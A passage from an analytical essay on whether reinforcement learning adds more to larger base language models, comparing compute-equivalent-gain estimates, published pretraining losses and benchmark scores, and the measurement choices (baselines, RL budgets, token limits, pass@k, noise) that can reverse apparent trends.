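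Ord's and Ho and Berg's estimates of the gain for early reasoning models roughly agree. The later OpenAI chart covers a roughly 1,000-fold increase in RL compute for o1, which the formula converts to 10x more pretraining, and Ho and Berg estimate about 9x. But Ord's figure comes from a maths competition and leaves out any gains from RL before the chart begins, while Ho and Berg's is for science questions.

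Ord's main concern is how much compute it takes to scale RL. The early RL runs were so small that a tenfold increase in RL compute might raise total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, as a launch chart suggested it did for xAI's Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. RL can therefore become a less efficient use of compute even if its return is the same on every base model.

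### Objections and a rival rate

Epoch AI replied in February 2026 that the data on RL scaling are too limited for strong conclusions. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of its first charts, and Ord estimated his slopes from only a few points. The slope also depends on the algorithm. In one study of RL scaling at much lower compute, a better recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to make its early RL runs efficient, because they were a small part of the training cost.

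A better algorithm that doubled the slope would change the exchange rate as much as the larger base in the example above. Comparing o1 with a later model on a larger base would therefore combine the effects of the algorithm and the base.

The reply also disputes that thinking will stay expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. Falling costs do not change the CEG of a given RL run, but they show that an exchange rate between RL and tokens can go out of date within a year. No such rate exists for tasks that a model cannot do with any amount of thinking until it has had more RL.

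Figures from Redwood Research imply a much better return to RL. On programming contests and AIME, o1-preview, o1 and o3 each beat the previous model by about one standard deviation of human performance, and each probably used about ten times more RL compute than the one before. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by about the same margin on exams, with perhaps 10 to 30 times more effective compute. These comparisons imply that a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth 10 to 30 times more pretraining, compared with 2.2 times in Ord's chain.

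Part of the gap comes from differences in the tests. Maths and programming answers can be checked automatically, so these fields suit RL especially well, while the exams included law school admissions and verbal reasoning tests. Redwood's figures use a single rate for all base models and don't compare small and large ones.

### Reasoning models built on nearly the same base

In November 2026, Pachocki published pretraining losses for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan published Anthropic's in December, along with scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post.

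| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
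| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so loss can be compared only between models from the same company.

These figures support the pairs Ho and Berg had to guess. GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, and so do the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Ho and Berg were least sure about o3, which might have had a newer base than GPT-4o, but the two models' losses are almost identical. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to RL.

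GPT-4.5 provides a rough way to convert that gap into compute, because its 10-point improvement over GPT-4o came mainly from pretraining. If GPT-4.5 used ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, o1's 15.5-point gain over GPT-4o would be equivalent to increasing pretraining compute about 35x, and o3's gain to increasing it about 160x. If GPT-4.5 used five times as much, the figures would be 12x and 34x. OpenAI's chart does not show which multiple is correct, because it plots loss against date. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training FLOPs on the horizontal axis.

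Both versions of the calculation give a larger CEG for o3 than for o1. The two models have almost the same base loss, so the increase must come from more RL, better RL or longer thinking. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet scores on Epoch AI's own version of the index kept rising after o3, from 147 for o3 to 150 for GPT-5 and 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro.

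In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw attributes the flat losses to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining for two years. Whatever the reason, OpenAI's first reasoning models were built on base models of nearly the same scale. The compute-equivalent gain grew over time across these models, but that could happen even if the gain did not depend on base scale.

Small differences in base scale would not help much, because errors in the estimates would then have a large effect on the apparent trend. Suppose the true CEG is 10 for two base models, one with twice the pretraining compute of the other, and that chance errors double the estimate for the larger one. The CEG would then appear to grow tenfold with each tenfold increase in compute. If the larger model had 1,000 times the compute of the smaller, the same error would make the CEG appear to grow by only 26% per tenfold increase.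 Ho and Berg's estimates range over a factor of 100, so the base models would have to be very far apart in compute to reveal a moderate trend.

Comparing the two companies does not isolate the effect of the base model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 7.6 points over a model that scored 132.9, while o1 gained 15.5 over a model that scored 127. The gain was smaller on the stronger base, but the companies also used different RL methods and unknown amounts of RL compute, and their models think for different lengths of time. Epoch AI finds it similarly hard to separate causes across the industry, because heavier RL, longer outputs and more inference compute all arrived within a few months of one another.

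### The stronger base models of 2026

OpenAI's base models have since improved quickly. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the models' losses and found that they fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. In principle, a wider range of base models makes a trend easier to detect, but RL was also changing over the same period.

A simple extrapolation shows how hard it is to separate the effect of RL from that of base model scale. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the index rose 10 points as loss fell by 0.028. At that rate, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 would score about 178 without any reasoning training, but Astra scores 176.4 with it. If this extrapolation were right, RL would have gone from adding 22 points in o3 to subtracting nearly 2 in Astra.

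That conclusion isn't credible. More probably, a given fall in loss now raises scores by fewer points, or the loss figures exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of its own code, and Mowshowitz mentions Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* offers some reassurance about the use of code, because measuring loss on code, web text or other data made little difference to the estimated relationship between loss and capability among 19 open models.

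机器之心 reports that METR, the evaluation group that published Cotra and colleagues' analysis, also found that progress on the capability index had not sped up in step with progress on the loss. This could mean that RL adds less to better base models, but it could equally mean that RL progress slowed for other reasons or that index points became harder to gain. The two published trends are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

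Anthropic has come closer to the comparison needed here. Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 entered post-training as one batch, with successively larger and stronger base models. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 scored 177.4 and 179.4 on the index after post-training, but estimating a CEG also requires scores for models without RL at several base scales. For example, if Fable's base model was 2 points ahead before RL, RL added the same number of points to both.

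Differences in post-training can also outweigh differences between base models. Anthropic's internal model from August 2026 had a lower pretraining loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points lower. Fable 5.2, a later model, had almost the same loss as the August model and scored 3.6 points higher. A line fitted to scores and losses from 2026 would therefore mix the effect of a better base model with several months of progress in post-training.

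A model can reach a lower loss without more compute. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed in December that the company trained most of its 2026 models with less than $10^{26}$ FLOPs, and many with far less. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. A forecaster could therefore know how the gain from RL changes as loss falls without knowing how it changes with pretraining compute.

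The companies' researchers and their critics disagree about how much RL depends on better base models. Pachocki holds that most other methods harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, which suggests that a better base should make RL more productive. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), he observed that a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. But this describes a finished model, and RL could produce the same leap from a much better base even if its compute-equivalent gain were the same at every scale.

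In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say it is unclear how much post-training progress depends on better base models. They think it is plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Even if they are right, the compute-equivalent gain from RL could still grow with base model scale, because RL could improve today's base models a lot and better ones even more.

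Ivanov's 19 open models allow a more direct test because they range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and their base losses can be measured. Adding a loss × release date term to his formula would show whether the gain in index points is larger on stronger base models. Converting that gain into a CEG would still require a curve of index score against pretraining compute for models without RL.

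## How far the estimates can be compared

The studies so far use different tests, baselines and amounts of RL. Some of these choices can turn a growing gain into a shrinking one without any change in the models.

### One set of scores, three trends

In an invented example, RL raises a small model's score from 20% to 40% and a large model's from 70% to 85%. Pretraining the large model took 100 times as much compute as pretraining the small one.

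The gain from RL shrinks with scale when measured in percentage points, from 20 for the small model to 15 for the large one. It grows when measured as the share of errors removed, which is a quarter for the small model (80% to 60%) and half for the large one (30% to 15%). It is nearly constant in log-odds, $\ln\frac{S}{1-S}$, where $S$ is the fraction of correct answers, at 0.98 for the small model and 0.89 for the large one.

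None of these figures is a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), which also requires a baseline curve of scores from pretraining alone. The example gives only two points on this curve, 20% and 70%, and the CEG depends on the curve's shape between and beyond them.

| If the baseline is a straight line in... | CEG, small model | CEG, large model |
|---|---|---|
| points | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| log-odds | 7.6 | 6.2 |
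| the logarithm of the error rate | 3.9 | 26 |

Each measure gives the right trend only if it changes linearly with the logarithm of pretraining compute. Testing more base models would show which measure does. A base model with ten times the large model's compute would score 95%, 88% or 82%, depending on which measure is linear (in the order of the table). Researchers therefore need to test base models larger than the largest one they train with RL.

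Few studies put gains from RL on a common compute scale. Hilton and colleagues' "intrinsic performance" does this for different games, but Tan and colleagues found no counterpart for large language models. The compute-equivalent gain could serve as one, but calculating it for Tan and colleagues' Qwen2.5 models requires the models' pre-RL scores, which they did not publish.

### Weak baselines

Suppose the small model's 20% came from a prompt with no solved examples, and adding some would have raised it to 30%. RL then adds only 10 points to the small model, compared with 15 to the large one. Correcting this one baseline score is enough to make the gain grow with scale on all three measures.

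Errors of this size do occur. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely shared papers on RL for language models and found that most reported much lower pre-RL scores than official releases or standardised tests did. In several cases, the reported score after RL was below the model's properly measured score before RL. Possible causes of the low pre-RL scores include unsuitable prompts, sampling settings and output limits, and programs that failed to recognise correct answers. RL can then raise the score just by teaching the model the expected format.

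But their comparison mixes two test set-ups, and a set-up that raises the baseline might also raise the score after RL. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing models the same way before and after RL. The table shows its results for Oat-Zero, an RL method applied to two Qwen2.5-Math base models. The last column gives the results for Alibaba's own instruct version of each model.

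| Test and model size | Base model | After RL | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, 1.5 billion | 51.7% | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| MATH500, 7 billion | 64.3% | 79.4% | 82.9% |
| OlympiadBench, 1.5 billion | 26.0% | 37.2% | 37.9% |
| OlympiadBench, 7 billion | 29.0% | 43.8% | 41.3% |

Whether the gain over the base model grows or shrinks with model size depends on the test. The gain falls from 21.8 points for the smaller model to 15.1 for the larger on MATH500, but rises from 11.2 to 14.8 on OlympiadBench.

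The choice of baseline matters even more. On both tests, the smaller model with RL beats the larger base model, so RL is worth more than a nearly fivefold increase in parameters. But the same RL model scores slightly lower than the instruct model of its own size, which would put the CEG below 1. The instruct models had their own post-training, however, so that comparison is between two post-training recipes.

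A weak baseline can also make the CEG too small. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.3% on MATH500 for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model with 1.5 billion parameters and 64.6% for the one with 7 billion. The smaller model's instruct version scored 57.5%, so the 3.3% probably reflects trouble with the test format more than a lack of mathematical knowledge. Another RL recipe, SimpleRL-Zoo, raised the smaller base model's score to 12.0%. On a straight line between the two base scores, that gain corresponds to only about 1.2 times as many parameters, because the 3.3% score makes the line far too steep.

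Good prompting reduces the problem. Bansal and colleagues put eight solved examples in the prompt when they tested their base checkpoints, which could not reliably follow instructions. A tougher baseline also changes how the base model's answers are sampled. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a method that favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability, but the method did not consistently recover the gain from RL on AIME problems. Better elicitation therefore doesn't seem to account for all of RL's benefit.

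Some model families improve with almost any RL. One of the papers that Chandak and colleagues checked reported that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 28.8 for correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama and OLMo models. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes conflicting results like these to how well a model already suits the task. If a small Qwen model is compared with a large Llama model, a difference in suitability could therefore look like an effect of scale.

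### How much RL each model gets

"The same amount of RL" has several meanings. Suppose the large model in the invented example has ten times the parameters and ten times the pretraining tokens of the small one, and that it gained 15 points from a run with the same RL FLOPs. If it gains 5 points per tenfold increase in RL compute, and both models' attempts have the same length, other ways of matching the amount of RL would give it larger gains.

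| What stays the same | RL compute, large relative to small | Tokens generated in RL | Large model's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL FLOPs | 1x | 0.1x | 15 points |
| RL steps | 10x | 1x | 20 points |
| RL's share of pretraining compute | 100x | 10x | 25 points |

The small model gained 20 points, so whether the gain shrinks, stays constant or grows with scale depends on the rule for setting RL compute. Fixed FLOPs is the best rule for testing whether a larger base makes a given amount of RL compute more valuable. A fixed share is more useful for forecasting what a developer who scales up both pretraining and RL will get, but it combines the effect of a larger base with that of more RL.

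Researchers can also run RL until scores level off, which could change which model gains more. If the 8-billion-parameter model and Scout both started at 20%, then on the curves that Khatri and colleagues fitted, the smaller model (with the standard batch) would gain about 20 points after about 2,500 GPU-hours, and Scout would gain 15. With unlimited RL, the smaller model would gain 41 points and Scout 51.

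Measuring ceilings takes a lot of compute. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, only the 20-million-parameter models trained for long enough to give usable estimates. Larger models would have needed roughly ten times more RL compute per run. The ten estimated ceilings ranged from 12% to 47% of puzzles solved and tended to be higher for models with lower pretraining loss.

Most comparisons therefore use the RL slope, which depends on how far each run has got. If RL follows an S-shaped curve from a starting score $R_0$ to a ceiling $A$, and $p$ is the fraction of the eventual gain achieved so far, Shen and colleagues' derivation gives

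$$\text{slope} = \gamma \ln(10)\,(A - R_0)\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $\gamma$ is the steepness of the curve. The slope peaks when $p$ is 0.5. At 0.1 or 0.9, it is only 36% of the peak. Two models with identical curves can therefore appear to respond very differently to RL if one is near the middle of its run and the other near the end.

Runs with the same total RL compute can also divide it differently. Wilhelm and Kao recommend reporting separate figures for generating attempts, updating the model and calculating rewards. The reward figure matters when a second network judges the answers. Suppose training takes eight FLOPs per parameter per token and judging takes two. A 7-billion-parameter judge would then use 54% of the total compute when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 2% when training a 70-billion-parameter one. With the same total, the larger model would have a much bigger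 share left for learning, which could make the gain seem to grow with scale.

### How long each model can think

The gain from RL also depends on the inference budget, as Ord's comparison of two Claude models at equal token counts showed.

Models of different sizes use different amounts of inference compute to write the same number of tokens, because each token takes more compute on a larger model. If RL has a CEG of 10, a developer could match it by pretraining a model with about 3.2 times the parameters on 3.2 times the tokens. Each token from that model would take 3.2 times as much compute. But if the smaller model with RL writes 30 times as many tokens per answer, each of its answers takes more than nine times as much compute as one from the larger base model.

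Comparisons across base model scales need either the same number of tokens for every model or a curve of score against tokens for each. A low token limit can bias the result against whichever model has learned to write the longest answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that cutting the maximum output length lowered scores, especially on problems with long solutions. Tan and colleagues limited outputs to 4,096 tokens, so their results largely exclude the benefit of very long reasoning. Ho and Berg's estimates include that benefit because they cover a model with a budget of 64,000 thinking tokens.

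### Attempts, saturation and noise

Most of the gain from RL can disappear when models are allowed several attempts per problem. DeepScaleR is a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with RL from a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1. In Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests on AIME 2024, it beat its starting model by 9.0 points in pass@1, 0.6 in pass@5 and 0.2 in pass@10. In chess, the number of attempts also changes the trend, because the CEG rises among the stronger models for pass@1 but shrinks towards 1 for pass@16.

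Differences in pretraining coverage may explain part of the disagreement over pass@k. Zhang and colleagues found that RL raised pass@128 only on problems outside the pretraining range. If pretraining covered more of a fixed test, RL could therefore stop improving pass@128 on that test while still improving pass@1.

An easy test can also hide a gain, as the easiest chess puzzles did for the strongest models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found that models trained with RL on a benchmark's training problems scored almost as well as models trained with RL on its test problems. They conclude that such benchmarks can't reliably detect further progress. If a large model reaches that point before a small one, its gain will look smaller than the small model's.

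Memorised test problems are another concern. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 80% of each MATH-500 problem. Three Qwen models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters still answered 58% to 60% correctly, compared with 2.8% for a small Llama model. On AIME 2025, which is newer but also much harder, the Qwen models scored 0% to 3.3%. Answering so many incomplete MATH-500 problems correctly still strongly suggests memorisation. The similar rates across the three Qwen models are mildly reassuring for comparisons by size, although the models come from different series.

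Scores can also rise because a model declines to answer less often, and a raw score does not separate this effect from a change in accuracy. On a test of factual questions, Tu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered and the RL-trained R1 left 81. On the questions both models attempted, accuracy was 27.5% for V3 and 34.6% for R1. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning left 103 questions unanswered, compared with 1,136 for the instruct version, but its accuracy on the questions both attempted was lower, at 10.0% compared with 12.5%.

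Finally, a trend in the gain is a difference between two differences, so it combines the noise in four scores. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the distilled model that DeepScaleR started from scored 28.7% on it, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. If all four scores were that noisy and came from single runs, the difference between the two gains would have a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Averaging ten runs for each score would reduce that to about 3 points, but the 5-point difference in the invented example would still be less than two standard deviations.

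The scores reported for Open-RS3, another model trained with RL from the same starting point, show how much noise and test settings can affect results. Its developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024. Tu and colleagues measured 30.9%, averaged over 32 runs, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, only 1 point above the starting model's score.

### What the main studies allow

The table shows how the gain from RL changes as base scale grows. "Estimated" marks trends that depend on scores inferred from fitted curves.

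| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed | Gain in score | Share of errors removed | Can a CEG be derived? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues, chess | Parameters and tokens | RL FLOPs, fine-tuning recipe | Grows in pass@1 (estimated); shrinks in pass@16 | Grows in pass@1 (estimated) | Yes, but the baseline is extrapolated for strong models |
| Qi and colleagues | Parameters and tokens | Fine-tuning and RL recipe | No clear trend | No clear trend | Roughly; depends on whether parameters or tokens increase |
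| Bansal and colleagues | Parameters: 1 and 4 billion | Pretraining tokens; RL until scores level off | Does not grow | Unclear | No, too few base models |
| Tan and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | Parameters: 0.5 to 72 billion | RL problems and recipe | Grows, then levels off (estimated) | Grows (estimated) | Roughly at 3 billion; lower bound at 7 billion |
| Khatri and colleagues | Model: 8 billion and Scout | RL recipe; long runs | Unknown, no starting scores | Unknown | No |
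| Li and colleagues, Qwen3 | Parameters: 4 and 8 billion | RL method | Grows in pass@1 | Grows in pass@1 | Not for pass@1, flat baseline |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues, Oat-Zero | Parameters: 1.5 and 7 billion | RL method and test set-up | Shrinks on MATH500; grows on OlympiadBench | Shrinks slightly on MATH500; grows on OlympiadBench | Lower bound for the smaller model |
| Ho and Berg | Company, model and benchmark | Fitting method | No trend with scale | No trend with scale | Yes, but not at different base scales |
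| Ord | RL compute and thinking | Base models, nearly | No trend with scale | No trend with scale | Only for longer RL relative to shorter RL |

Tan and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5 and Llama series with the same reinforcement learning algorithm and tested them on the same problems. Their results for the two series are therefore the easiest pair to compare, although the models' pretraining differed.

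Qi and colleagues' results can also be partly compared with Bansal and colleagues'. Both groups trained models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on mathematics, and neither found a reliably larger gain in points for the larger model. The sizes of the gains can't be compared, because Qi and colleagues started RL from fine-tuned models, while Bansal and colleagues started from base models.

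The chess and Qwen2.5 slopes use different units, but both can be converted to the percentage of errors removed by a tenfold increase in RL compute. According to the chess fits, an increase from $10^{19}$ to $10^{20}$ FLOPs removes 1.9% of errors at a pretraining loss of 0.60 and 4.8% at 0.50. In Qwen2.5, a tenfold increase removes 1% of errors for the smallest model and 23% for the largest. The slope rises with base scale in both studies, although the percentages depend on the difficulty of the tests.

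Some other pairs of estimates aren't comparable, though they appear to be. Ho and Berg's CEG of about 9 for o1 is close to the 8.3 calculated for one of the chess models. But the o1 figure includes the benefit of much longer thinking, and its RL probably used far less compute than pretraining. The chess figure compares RL with a fine-tuned baseline, and its RL run used more compute than any pretraining run in the sweep. Khatri and colleagues' ceilings also can't confirm or contradict Tan and colleagues' slopes, because a model with a higher ceiling can still improve more slowly at a given amount of RL compute.
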